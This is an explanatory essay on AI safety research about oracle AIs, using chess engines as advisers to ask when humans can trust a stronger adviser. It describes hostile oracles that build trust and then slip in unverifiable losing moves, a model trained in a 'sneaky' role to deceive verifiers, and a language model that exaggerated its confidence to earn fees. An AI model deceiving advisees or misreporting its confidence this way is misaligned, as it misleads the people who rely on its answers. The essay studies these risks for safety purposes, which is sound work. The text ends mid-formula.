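# Can humans safely act on a superhuman oracle's advice? The evidence from chess

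## Chess engines as superhuman advisers

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses and evaluates chess moves. The two best known, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, are free, and either will beat any human while running on an ordinary laptop. Engines have been definitively superhuman since 2005 at the latest, according to McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. People still play chess, and they now use engines as advisers, though hardly any of them can check most of the advice they take. Professionals prepare their openings with an engine, amateurs run their lost games through one to find their mistakes, and broadcasters show an engine's evaluation beside the board.

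That habit bears on a proposal in AI safety to let a very capable AI only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, call such a system an Oracle AI and define it as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. One reason is that people act on its answers, so an oracle can steer events through a questioner who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

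A chess engine is a working oracle for a narrow domain. It takes in a position and returns advice, and a person decides whether to play the move. The rules of chess define success, a bad answer can lose only one game, and nobody built Stockfish to mislead its users. A general oracle might lack all three of these safeguards. Still, chess has a long record of people acting on advice they could not check, which can help us study when a person (the advisee) can safely follow a much stronger adviser.

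### What an engine outputs

The user sets up a position. The engine returns a ranked list of moves, a number for each, and the line of play that would follow if both sides kept choosing the engine's top moves. For the opening position the list might begin with the king's pawn advance e4 at +0.30, then the queen's pawn advance d4 at +0.27, each with a dozen further moves attached. (The figures are illustrative. A plus sign usually means that White stands better.)

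An engine's evaluation is a number traditionally measured in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so +0.30, or 30 centipawns, once meant an advantage worth about a third of a pawn. Stockfish's developers have since redefined it. According to the Stockfish FAQ, +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 means equal chances with a draw nearly certain. These probabilities apply when engines play the rest of the game. A club player at +1.00 against another club player may not have a 50% chance of winning, and one at 0.00 may be about to lose. Engines can also use different scales, because a programmer can rescale the numbers without changing which moves the engine plays, as long as the ranking of the moves stays the same.

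A chess engine evaluates a position using a search and an evaluation function. The search looks ahead through every legal move, every reply, and every answer to that reply. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so three moves by each side give 30^6, or roughly 730 million, sequences. The search has to stop at some depth, where the evaluation function scores each position without looking further. The search then passes these scores back up the tree, keeping the highest on White's turns and the lowest on Black's, assuming each side picks its best move. The score that reaches the top is the engine's evaluation, and the moves that lead to the position it came from are the expected line.

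Stockfish reduces its work with a method called alpha-beta search. Suppose the search has already found a move that guarantees White +0.30, and then finds that Black has a reply to a second move that leaves White at −0.50. It can reject the second move without examining Black's other replies, because Black can always choose that one. This lets the engine search much deeper in the same time without changing its answer at a given depth.

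Leela's neural network gives each legal move in a position a probability and estimates the result of the game. Its search, Monte Carlo tree search, adds positions to a tree one at a time and returns most often to moves that the network rates as likely or that have turned out well so far. A move's value is roughly the average of the estimates for the positions searched after it.

In 2020 McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues described Stockfish's evaluation function as a set of rules that human experts had developed to assign values to the pieces and their positions relative to one another. Users could read those rules. The Stockfish team has since replaced them with a neural network, and trained the network for the newest version, *Stockfish 19* (2026), on hundreds of billions of positions. The network has made the engine stronger, but a user who wants to know why a position is worth +0.60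 can no longer look up how much each rule contributed.

### How far ahead engines are

Chess measures strength by Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If a player leads an opponent by D points, the formula for the expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 700 points, the exponent is −700/400 = −1.75, and 10^(−1.75) is about 0.018, so the expected score is 1/1.018, or about 98%. Over a hundred games, that could mean 96 wins and 4 draws. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%.

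*Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2023), puts human chess ratings at around 600 for an adult beginner, 2000 to 2200 for an expert, 2200 to 2400 for a master, and 2400 to 2600 for a typical international master or grandmaster. Magnus Carlsen has the highest rating as of December 2026, at 2804, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026).

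Hobbyists compile separate rating lists for engines by playing them against one another. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) rated Stockfish 18, running on a single processor, at 3612 in February. Stockfish 19 followed in September, and its developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over Stockfish 18.

A chess rating predicts results only within its own pool of players, and Stockfish 18's rating of 3612 comes from a different pool than Carlsen's 2804. The 808-point difference therefore doesn't show that Stockfish would score 99% against him, as it would if they shared a pool. Even the same engine can have very different ratings on different lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess variants with shuffled starting positions. If both ratings were on the same scale, Stockfish 18 would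 be expected to score 82% against itself. The lists therefore can't be used to measure exactly how far engines are ahead of people, though nobody in chess doubts that the gap is very large.

### How a person can check a move

Verification means establishing that advice is good without relying on trust in its source. A chess player can attempt this in several ways, which fail in different situations.

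The most direct way to check an engine's move is to calculate what follows from it. This can be much easier than finding the move, since the player only has to examine the opponent's replies. The difficulty depends on how many replies there are. If the advice is a three-move attack in which each check leaves the opponent two legal replies, there are 2^3, or 8, lines to examine, which a decent club player can do. If the advice is a quiet move and the opponent has thirty replies each time, there are 30^3, or 27,000, lines over three moves, and they may lead to nothing more definite than a slightly better position. The engine's expected line is of limited help because it contains only one reply at each step. The player can enter a different reply and see how the engine responds, but this relies on the same engine whose advice is being checked.

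Strong players rarely calculate everything. They look for the reason behind a move, such as putting a knight on a square from which no pawn can drive it away, or stopping the opponent's plan before it starts. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) trace how masters such as Wilhelm Steinitz and Aron Nimzowitsch developed this vocabulary of reasons. A reason lets a player judge a move without going through thousands of lines, but it is weak evidence, because a move can follow every principle and still lose a piece in four moves. Engine moves come without reasons, so the player has to guess one or ask a language model for a commentary. Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that a fluent explanation may be wrong or may be unrelated to the process that chose the move. They surveyed 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that explanation was much less explored than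 assessing positions and choosing moves.

When an engine's recommendation looks odd, most people ask a second engine. This is a good way to catch a programming bug or a search that stopped too early. Agreement between two engines is stronger evidence the more independent they are, but they are less independent than their different designs suggest. A strong Leela network rescored all of the positions used to train Stockfish 19. If that network misjudges some type of position, Stockfish may well have learned the same misjudgement, and a user who consults both will see them agree. Disagreement is more informative, though it doesn't show which engine is right.

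A player can also test a recommended move by playing it, but the result of the game depends on dozens of other moves by both sides, and a player who makes a bad move often still wins. Even the 44-point Elo gap between Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19 gives the stronger engine an expected score of only about 56%. Counting only wins and losses, it would take about 250 games for a 56% score to be two standard errors above 50%. Engine developers can play that many games overnight, but a person deciding on one move in one game cannot, and would learn the result only after deciding.

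For positions with very few pieces, endgame tables are better than an engine's judgement. Programmers have built them by working backwards from every possible checkmate, one move at a time, until they know whether each position is won, lost or drawn with best play. Complete tables cover the positions with seven or fewer pieces, including kings, so a player can look up the move. The player still has to trust the program that built the table, but other people can write their own and compare the results.

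The tables also show that the other methods fail even with few pieces on the board. In one six-piece ending, White has a king, a rook and a knight against a king and two knights. From the hardest winning position, White forces checkmate in 262 moves if both sides play perfectly. (In a tournament, Black could claim a draw long before that, after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.) No grandmaster can calculate 262 moves. The known principles don't help much either, because the pieces seem to wander about the board for long stretches, and a single careless move can throw away the win without any visible sign. A grandmaster can win by copying the moves from the table, but without it could not tell whether most of those moves were brilliant or pointless. No table covers the middlegame, which can have up to 32 pieces on the board.

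### Error, misuse and deception

Following a stronger adviser can go wrong because the adviser is mistaken. The best-known case involves an opponent rather than an adviser, but the mechanism is the same. In the second game of their 1997 match, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, resigned to IBM's Deep Blue, a machine far weaker than today's engines. Within a day, analysts found that he could probably have forced a draw by moving his queen to e3 and then giving a series of checks. Deep Blue had mistakenly allowed the draw. Kasparov seems to have assumed that a machine that had played so well until then would not make such a mistake, and he did not look hard enough for the draw.

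Sound advice can also harm a person who lacks the skill to follow it through. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues observe that algorithms approach problems so differently from people that they can be "even dangerous for humans to follow". For example, a chess engine might recommend a sacrifice at +1.50 when keeping the advantage requires finding the only good move five times in a row. A player with an 80% chance of finding each move will find all five about a third of the time, and otherwise may end up a piece down. That player could be better off with a quieter move at +0.60, even though the engine's ranking is correct for someone who can play the rest of the line as well as the engine. The danger is smaller when the player can consult the engine at every move rather than only the first.

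A hostile oracle adds the danger of deception. It aims to make the advisee lose while seeming helpful, and because it is the stronger player, it can also judge which bad moves will look good. Ordinary engines have no such aim, so studying this danger in chess requires deliberately building a dishonest adviser. Deception differs from plain error in where the bad moves fall. In a forty-move game where the advisee can verify thirty moves, an honest engine that makes one mistake at a random point will make it among the ten unverifiable moves a quarter of the time, and the advisee will catch it the other three quarters of the time. A hostile oracle that can identify the thirty verifiable moves will give good advice on all of them and put its one losing move among the other ten every time.

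## When advice from an adviser of unknown intent is worth following

A hostile oracle can do harm only if the advisee listens to it. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes building friendly and hostile chess oracles to find out when an advisee should listen. Before the game, a random draw assigns the player one of the two kinds. Both are much stronger than the player and the opponent. The player knows the odds but not the result, and the odds are bad enough that following all of the advice would be worse than ignoring all of it. The player can therefore gain only by working out which advice to follow.

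### The proposed experiment

The experiment needs four players: the advisee, the friendly oracle, the hostile oracle and the opponent. All four would be programs at first, because training might take millions of games. Miller and colleagues suggest the method behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. More computing power would make the oracles stronger than the advisee.

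Before each of the advisee's moves, the oracle would send a message containing one suggested move, several moves, or moves with reasons, depending on the version of the experiment. Researchers could also vary the length of the messages or let the advisee ask questions, to see whether this helps the advisee or makes it easier for a hostile oracle to deceive them.

The opponent would train separately and never adapt to the oracles, because Miller and colleagues expect people to first ask a powerful oracle about the natural world, such as how to cure cancer, rather than start by using it against rivals who know about it. The advisee and the opponent should also be equally strong without help, so that any advantage can be traced to the oracle. Even if they started as copies of one program, training with oracles would probably change how the advisee plays on its own, so researchers would have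 to test both without an oracle and adjust their computing power until they were equally strong.

The main result would be the probability of friendliness below which the advisee ignores the oracle. Miller and colleagues write that a threshold of 40% would be worse news for handling a powerful oracle than one of 20%. To check whether the advisee follows the advice, they would have it choose a move before seeing the oracle's suggestions, then let it keep that move or switch to a suggested one. Without this step, an advisee that happened to agree with the oracle would appear to have followed its advice.

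After training, people could take the advisee's place. The paper contains no experimental results, but people have since played games with human advisers who might be lying.

### The threshold for following blindly

Suppose the advisee cannot judge advice at all and has to choose between following all of it and following none. Let w be the advisee's chance of winning unaided, g the chance with friendly advice and h the chance with hostile advice, leaving draws aside. If the oracle is friendly with probability p, an advisee who follows it wins with probability

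p × g + (1 − p) × h

Following is better when this is greater than w. Rearranging gives

p > (w − h) / (g − h)

In an even game, w is 0.5. If friendly advice raises the chance of winning to 0.95 and hostile advice lowers it to 0.02, the threshold is 0.48/0.93, or about 52%. (These figures, like all unsourced figures in this section, are illustrative.) An advisee should therefore follow the oracle if they are 60% sure that it is friendly, but not if they are only 40% sure.

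The threshold is much lower in a nearly lost position, because bad advice can't reduce the player's chances much further. If w is 0.05 and the other two numbers stay the same, the threshold is 0.03/0.93, or about 3%. The 95% chance with friendly advice is a high estimate here, because even a perfect player can't always rescue a lost game. But if friendly advice raised the chance only to 30%, the threshold would still be 11%.

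Miller and colleagues point out that we would learn little from an experiment that kept putting the advisee in such positions. They suggest tracking the advisee's estimate of its winning chances and comparing it with how often the advisee changes its move because of the advice. Another option is a game in which the advisee can always end up much worse off, such as a version of Go where it tries to maximise its final score.

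By contrast, a player who is winning should usually stop taking advice from a source of doubtful intent, because at w = 0.9 the threshold rises to 0.88/0.93, or about 95%.

The same formula gives a rule that Miller and colleagues state for a guessing game. A prize is behind one of N doors, the oracle knows which one, and the advisee can open only one door. The chance of winning is w = 1/N with a random guess, g = 1 with a friendly oracle's advice, and h = 0 with a hostile oracle's advice. The advisee should therefore follow the advice if the oracle's chance of being friendly is above 1/N. With a hundred doors, the advisee should follow an oracle that is 98% likely to be hostile, because a 2% chance of the prize is better than the 1% chance from guessing.

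This is encouraging for questions that people have almost no chance of answering themselves, as long as a wrong answer does no harm. For many real questions, a wrong answer does harm. A hostile oracle could recommend a drug that kills patients who would have recovered without it. Then h is far below w, and the threshold can be close to 100%.

An advisee who can judge some of the advice should do better than one who follows blindly. Rejecting suspicious moves stops some of the sabotage, which raises h, but also throws away some good advice, which lowers g. Suppose that in an even game this raises h from 0.02 to 0.30 and lowers g from 0.95 to 0.80. The threshold then falls from 52% to 0.20/0.50, or 40%. If better judgement raises h to 0.425 and g stays at 0.80, the threshold falls to 0.075/0.375, or 20%. The difference between the 40% and 20% that Miller and colleagues compare could therefore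 come from how well the advisee filters out bad advice without losing too much of the good.

A hostile oracle would adapt to this filter. Miller and colleagues expect it to steer the game towards positions where it can suggest a move that looks good but turns out to be bad a few moves later. To do this, the oracle must understand the advisee as well as chess, since different players find different moves convincing. The plan can fail if the opponent misses the refutation, which might give the advisee time to notice the problem and stop listening. And if the oracle gives good advice for too long to win trust, the advisee may reach a position that it can win alone.

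### How a good answer can earn trust

A friendly oracle can't prove that it is friendly by saying so, because a hostile oracle can make the same claim. Game theorists study such problems using equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can do better by changing only their own. In a separating equilibrium, friendly and hostile oracles behave differently, so the advisee can tell which it has. In a pooling equilibrium, they behave the same way, so the advisee has no reason to change its original estimate of the odds that the oracle is friendly.

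Miller and colleagues illustrate separation with a game in which the advisee must open two doors, one after the other. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest are empty. The oracle knows what is behind each door and suggests a door before each choice.

Suppose there are ten doors, and the great prize is worth 100 and the small prize 10. The advisee opens the first door the oracle suggests. If the great prize is there, the advisee follows the second suggestion too. Otherwise, the advisee ignores the oracle and picks one of the other nine doors at random.

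A friendly oracle will suggest the great prize and then the small one, so the advisee gets 110. A hostile oracle could suggest the great prize to win trust and then an empty door, but this would leave the advisee with 100. If it suggests an empty door first, the advisee stops listening and chooses at random, which gets it 110/9, or about 12, on average. Because the hostile oracle wants the advisee to do badly, it suggests the empty door first, even though this reveals that it is hostile.

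Finding the great prize is therefore good evidence that the oracle is friendly. A friendly oracle and a hostile one both know where the prize is, but the hostile one would lose too much by leading the advisee to it, because it could then use the advisee's trust only to keep the advisee from a prize worth 10.

Opening the first suggested door must also be better than ignoring the oracle and opening two doors at random, which wins 22 on average. With average winnings in place of winning chances, the threshold formula gives (22 − 12.2)/(110 − 12.2), or 10%, so the advisee should follow the first suggestion if the chance that the oracle is friendly is above 10%. With ten doors, this is the same 1/N threshold as in the simpler game.

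Now suppose that one of the empty doors has a trap, which costs 1,000 if the advisee opens that door second but nothing if the advisee opens it first. A hostile oracle does much more damage by first suggesting the great prize than by first suggesting an empty door. The prize wins the advisee's trust, and the oracle can then send the advisee into the trap, for a total of −900. If the oracle suggests an empty door first, the advisee ignores the oracle and makes a random second choice, which gives about −99 on average.

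Both oracles now make the same first suggestion, so the advisee can no longer infer which one it has from finding the great prize. For the second door, following the advice gives 10 if the oracle is friendly and −1,000 if it is hostile, while a random choice gives −110 on average. Following the advice is therefore at least as good as choosing randomly only if the probability that the oracle is friendly is at least (−110 + 1,000)/(10 + 1,000), or about 88%. Unless the advisee was at least that confident before the game, it shouldn't follow the second suggestion, however good the first one was.

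Miller and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the game with a trap has no separating equilibrium because a hostile oracle would copy anything that made the advisee trust a friendly one. A friendly oracle could suggest the trapped door first, when it is harmless, and then the great prize. A hostile oracle wouldn't want to copy this, because using up the only trap would leave the advisee with a total of at least 0, compared with an average of −99 if the oracle started with an empty door. The first suggestion is therefore good evidence of friendliness, provided that the advisee can tell the opened trap from an empty door and there is no second trap. The advisee gives up only the small prize by following it.

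In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel analysed the more general problem of trusting someone whose motives are uncertain. In his models, people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting that reputation. A long record of good advice is therefore weaker evidence when the adviser could gain more from one betrayal than it gave up by being helpful until then.

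Chess has features of both door games. Giving good advice works against a hostile oracle's goal, because each strong move improves the advisee's position, but one terrible move can still lose a winning game. The advisee can protect itself by listening less as its position improves. If it stops taking advice at a 90% chance of winning, a hostile oracle that helped it get there has probably helped it win. This protection would be weaker if the advisee couldn't tell that it was winning, or if it needed the oracle's help to finish the game.

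### Why a friendly oracle may recommend a weaker move

The best move can look strange, and an advisee who knows that the oracle may be hostile has good reason to reject strange moves. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that a friendly oracle may need to recommend moves that are strong and also look strong to the advisee.

Suppose the advisee's own move gives a 50% chance of winning. The oracle's best move would raise this to 80%, but the advisee would accept it only 30% of the time and otherwise play their own move. Recommending it therefore gives an overall chance of 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50%, or 59%. Recommending a more natural move that gives a 65% chance, and that the advisee would accept 90% of the time, gives 63.5%. A friendly oracle should therefore recommend the natural move, even though its chance of winning is 15 percentage points lower than that of the best move, which the advisee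 could play if they trusted the oracle.

An advisee who trusts the oracle completely may still need a simpler move if it has to continue alone. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how hard engine lines are to follow using a model in which the chance of finding the best move is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Here Δ is the gap in centipawns between the best and second-best moves, and Δ₀ describes how well the player can tell moves apart. Barthelemy set Δ₀ at 100 for beginners and 10 for experts. If the gap is always 50 centipawns, a beginner finds the best move 62% of the time and finds eight in a row, counting both sides' moves, about 2% of the time. An expert finds all eight about 95% of the time.

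Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship and concluded that most engine lines are too complex for players below expert level. That conclusion probably overstates the problem, because the model rates a choice between two nearly equal moves as very difficult, even though choosing the worse one barely weakens the player's position.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues tested the effect of follow-up play more directly in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026). They trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating would move and how their games would end. They could then compare Stockfish's best move with the move that would give the best result if a human of that rating played the rest of the game.

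In simulations with one piece of advice per game, the human-aware move beat Stockfish's move by over 2 percentage points for players rated 800, but by only about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. Narayanan and colleagues then had 20 people play 600 games from positions where the simulations predicted a difference of at least 20 points. The human-aware moves did significantly better for players rated below 2000, and about as well as Stockfish's for stronger players. Because the researchers chose positions with large predicted differences, the gains in an ordinary game would be much smaller. Each game began after the recommended move, so players couldn't reject the advice, and the experiment didn't test whether they would trust it.

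The advantage of the human-aware moves disappeared when advice was frequent enough. In the simulations, these moves were better for players rated 800 when the program chose up to half of the player's moves, but for players rated 2400 only when it chose up to about 5%. Above those levels, Stockfish's moves won more often. An advisee who can consult a trusted oracle on every move should therefore usually want the strongest oracle.

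A chess engine that is much weaker on its own can still be the better partner. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong engines with a version of Maia, a program that imitates human players, trained to play like people rated about 1100 online. Before each move, a coin flip decided whether the engine or Maia would play it, and neither could consult the other. One engine took account of the possible coin flips and Maia's likely moves over the next two turns. Its team scored 66.5% against a team of Maia and the engine Leela, though it scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Another engine, which planned ahead using only Maia's predictions, scored 0.5% against Leela alone but still won as part of a team.

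These results show that the strongest player isn't always the best partner, but they don't measure how understandable the moves were. Some of the advantage came from setting traps for the other team's weak player. No humans took part, and one of the three engines Hamade and colleagues built showed no immediate benefit to its own partner's moves.

### Training an adviser to be easy to check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a setup similar to the friendly and hostile oracles, but with school maths problems instead of chess. The researchers trained a language model to solve the problems in two roles, one helpful and one sneaky. In both roles, the model earned a reward for convincing a smaller model, the verifier, but its solution had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The researchers alternated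 between training the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones and training the larger model to persuade the updated verifier.

As the adviser trained against a weak program, people with limited time became better at judging its helpful solutions but worse at judging its sneaky ones. The training therefore also made the adviser better at deceiving them. The method relied on problems with known answers so that the researchers could reward correct solutions.

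The helpful model also became less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the helpful model was 60% accurate and the other 80%. Their own experiment with smaller models showed a bigger gap, 22.3% compared with 57.0%.

Kim and Lee avoided nearly all of this loss by training one model to find the answer and another to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier could check, without changing the answer. This gave an accuracy of 56.9%. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

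A chess oracle could likewise choose the best move first and then look for the clearest explanation of it. This could reduce the need for weaker moves, but only when a clear explanation exists. Most of the moves in a 262-move forced win may have no explanation that a person could check.

### Advisers that want people to rely on them

An adviser can mislead people without wanting them to fail. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and it can report either to the user. She can then pay the fee to delegate the task, or do it herself, which takes more effort but always succeeds.

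The user should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 1 − (e − c)/r, where r is the value of success, e is the cost of her own effort and c is the agent's fee. With r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, this threshold is 70%. She could learn from a truthful report whether the agent's chance is above the threshold. But some agents are strategic and report whatever will earn them the most in fees, and the user doesn't know whether hers is strategic or honest. Unless she delegates, she also doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded.

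Arghal and colleagues proved that truthful reporting by the strategic agents is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. A user who expects every agent to tell the truth will attribute a confident agent's failure to bad luck, because honest agents sometimes fail too. A strategic agent can therefore claim high confidence on a task that it will probably fail, collect the fee and keep its reputation. If its reputation is good enough that the user would still trust it after a failure, a strategic agent will exaggerate its confidence on every hard task.

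Strategic agents can also gain by reporting low confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. Honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks, so when they are common, a low report can't be a better sign than a high one.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chance of success on each task, so it did not have to estimate its own ability. The model still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On real maths questions, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, its average confidence was about 10 percentage points too high when the researchers simply asked for it and 19 points too high in the game.

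By their calculation, a user who took these exaggerated reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Knowing exactly how the agent exaggerates would recover only 29% of that loss. If an agent reports high confidence on most hard tasks as well as nearly all easy ones, even a sceptical user can't tell from the report which kind of task she has. The user in these calculations was a mathematical rule, and a real person might respond differently.

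Chess engine evaluations also express confidence, but Stockfish isn't paid when a player follows its advice. If an oracle's developer profits when people rely on it, the oracle could have a reason to exaggerate its confidence, even if nobody designed it to deceive.

### Limits and dangers of the proposal

Miller and colleagues consider oracles only moderately promising for AI safety, and expect them to work for a short time at best. Their experiment would not prepare people for an oracle that could manipulate users into acting against their own interests in ways they would normally resist. A chess oracle that can only suggest moves has little opportunity to do this. They also worry that AI developers who learn to outsmart a chess oracle might wrongly conclude they could handle a much more powerful one.

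To see whether the results generalise, they would repeat the experiment with other games, different odds that an oracle is friendly and different gaps in strength. They would also test oracles whose goals only partly conflict with the advisee's, such as one that only wants the opponent's queen to be captured. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) added that if players couldn't use the oracles to improve their chess, the oracle approach to AI safety would be less likely to be useful. Success in chess would be weaker evidence for the approach, because a general oracle would have many more ways to deceive.

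The 2020 paper also warns of information hazards, meaning knowledge that could cause harm if it spread. A convincing bad chess move is harmless outside the game, but the same training could produce dangerous designs in other fields. A hostile oracle advising on a simulated bridge would look for a flaw that engineers can't see. Someone could use the design to sabotage a real bridge, or an engineer could copy it by mistake. In simulated biology, the oracle might find a deadly virus that looks beneficial. The method for building hostile oracles could also help people who wanted to use them against others. Miller and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes erase a hostile oracle's strategies before anyone sees them, though this would make it harder to learn how the oracle deceived its advisee.

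## Experiments in which the adviser is honest

An advisee who rejects good advice gains little even from a friendly oracle. Their chance of winning with friendly advice, g in the threshold formula, depends on how much of the advice they accept and how well they play afterwards. Several researchers have studied both in chess players, using advisers who were trying to help, though not all of the advisers were strong.

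### How often players reject a master's answer

*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) tested 102 tournament players in Lebanon. Each player evaluated 20 positions from past games by choosing whether White or Black was ahead, and whether the advantage was slight (0.7 pawns) or large (2.4 pawns). With four possible answers, a player who guessed would be right a quarter of the time. The correct answers came from engine analysis.

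The players worked through the positions in two rounds of ten. In each round, they had eight minutes to write down their own answers, then four minutes to change them after seeing a human adviser's answers to the same positions. Miller and colleagues proposed the same order for chess oracles. The adviser in one round was an International Master rated 2335, who got 75% of the positions right. The adviser in the other was an unrated casual player, who got 15% right. The researchers told about half of the players which adviser they had in each round, and told the rest that it was equally likely to be either. As an incentive, they picked one of each player's answers at random and paid $10 if it was correct.

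The master's advice helped, but much less than it could have. Both halves of the players gained 9.6 percentage points. The share of correct answers rose from 41.2% to 50.8% among the higher-rated half, and from 32.9% to 42.5% among the lower-rated half, most of whom had no official rating. If every player had copied the master's answers, both groups would have scored 75%.

Bouacida and colleagues also calculated what the players would have scored by following an adviser whenever the adviser was more accurate than they were. The higher-rated and lower-rated players each gained 9.6 points, but by this rule they would have gained another 22.0 and 30.0 points respectively. The higher-rated players therefore achieved about 30% of the available improvement, and the lower-rated players about 24%.

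Those estimates are somewhat unfair to the players who didn't know which adviser they had. Under the rule, such a player should follow all advice if their own accuracy is below 45%, the average of the two advisers. The calculation then includes what they would have gained in the master's round, but not what they would have lost in the casual player's round. The estimates are fairer for the players who knew they were seeing the master's answers. These players missed 21.1 points in the higher-rated half and 27.7 in the lower-rated half, which is still most of the possible gain.

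Players disagreed with the master on about six in ten positions. For each adviser, the table gives the share of disagreements in which players kept their own answer and the share in which they copied the adviser's.

| What the player knew about the adviser | Kept own answer, lower-rated half | Kept own answer, higher-rated half | Copied adviser, lower-rated half | Copied adviser, higher-rated half |
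|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was the master | 46.8% | 52.5% | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| It was the casual player | 78.8% | 83.9% | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| It was equally likely to be either | 64.3% | 79.7% | 27.3% | 15.3% |

In the remaining cases, players switched to a third answer, usually one closer to the adviser's. Lower-rated players compromised in this way in 12.3% of their disagreements with the master. Compromise makes sense when a close answer earns something, but here only the exact answer did, and a third answer could be right only if the player and the master were both wrong.

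The rated players had an average rating of 1490. By the Elo formula, the master would score about 99% against an opponent of that strength. Players knew the master's rating and still kept their own answer in about half of their disagreements with the master.

The threshold formula also shows what the players should have done when they didn't know which adviser they had. With w as the player's own accuracy, g as 75% and h as 15%, the threshold is (32.9 − 15)/(75 − 15), or about 30%, for an average player in the lower-rated half, and about 44% for one in the higher-rated half. The chance of having the master was 50%, so both should have copied everything. By not doing so, the higher-rated players gave up only about 4 points of average score, and the lower-rated players about 12. None of them knew the advisers' exact accuracy, but they had little reason to expect an adviser to do worse than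 guessing.

A player who could recognise a good answer would have done better than either rule, but Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could do this. After adjustment for the position and the player's rating, players who didn't know who the adviser was were only about 2 percentage points less likely to keep their own answer when the advice came from the master, a difference that could easily be chance. For players who did know, the difference was about 19 points. The players were judging the adviser's reputation and learned almost nothing from the answers themselves. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people could sort an oracle's good answers from its bad ones, though the test was hard. The advice was a bare number, which gives a player less to examine than a recommended move, and players had four minutes for ten positions, or 24 seconds for each.

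It's less clear why players rejected so much advice when they knew it came from a master. Bouacida and colleagues suggest overconfidence or a preference for making one's own decisions. They gave the players a questionnaire about how much they like to be in control, but the answers didn't predict who would stick to their own evaluations. Giving their own answer first may also have made players less willing to take the advice, because people who have worked on a problem for a while tend to stay near their first answer.

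The result may not apply to advice from engines. Bouacida and colleagues chose human advisers partly because chess players have regarded computer analysis as the gold standard since Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so players who reject half of a master's corrections might accept nearly all of Stockfish's.

### What happens after the recommended move

Evaluating a position is a single decision, but a player who accepts a recommended move during a game still has to find the moves that follow.

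*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, a 2025 working paper by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, describes an experiment with engine advice in full games. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, ranging from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held master titles. In some games, the program showed the player the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it marked such moments as important but suggested no move (an "attention signal"). In the remaining games, the players had no help.

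Players did better with either signal than with none. Action signals improved the critical move more than attention signals did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect. With attention signals, play also improved in the moves that followed.

The later mistakes didn't cancel out the benefit of the recommended move. Suppose, for illustration, that the recommended move is 100 centipawns better than the player's own choice, and each of the next four moves is 10 centipawns worse than it would have been. The player is still 60 centipawns better off, but measuring the benefit only at the recommended move would give 100.

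Poulidis and colleagues think the recommendations interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school site that first published their article, quotes a participant who said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

The thinking times suggest that the players had also postponed some of their analysis. Finding a move alone usually involves planning for the likely replies, so a player who quickly copies a move has to start from nothing on the next turn. That would explain why players were fast at the recommended move but slow afterwards, whereas simple laziness would make them fast at both.

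The value of an attention signal depended heavily on the player's strength. It gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of an action signal, while less experienced players gained less and often needed to see the move. This would make sense if strong players mainly need to know when to think hard, while weaker players mainly struggle to find the right move even when they do. An attention signal also requires less trust, because the player still chooses the move. If the program flags an unimportant moment, the player wastes some time on the clock.

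A third possible cause of the later mistakes is the position that the engine's move leads to. This is the problem behind the human-aware advice of Narayanan and colleagues. Their method uses two quantities for a player of a given rating. Q(s, a) is the player's expected score after making move a in position s and then playing the rest of the game in their usual way. V(s) is the expected score if the player chooses this move as well. The benefit of recommending move a is

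Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

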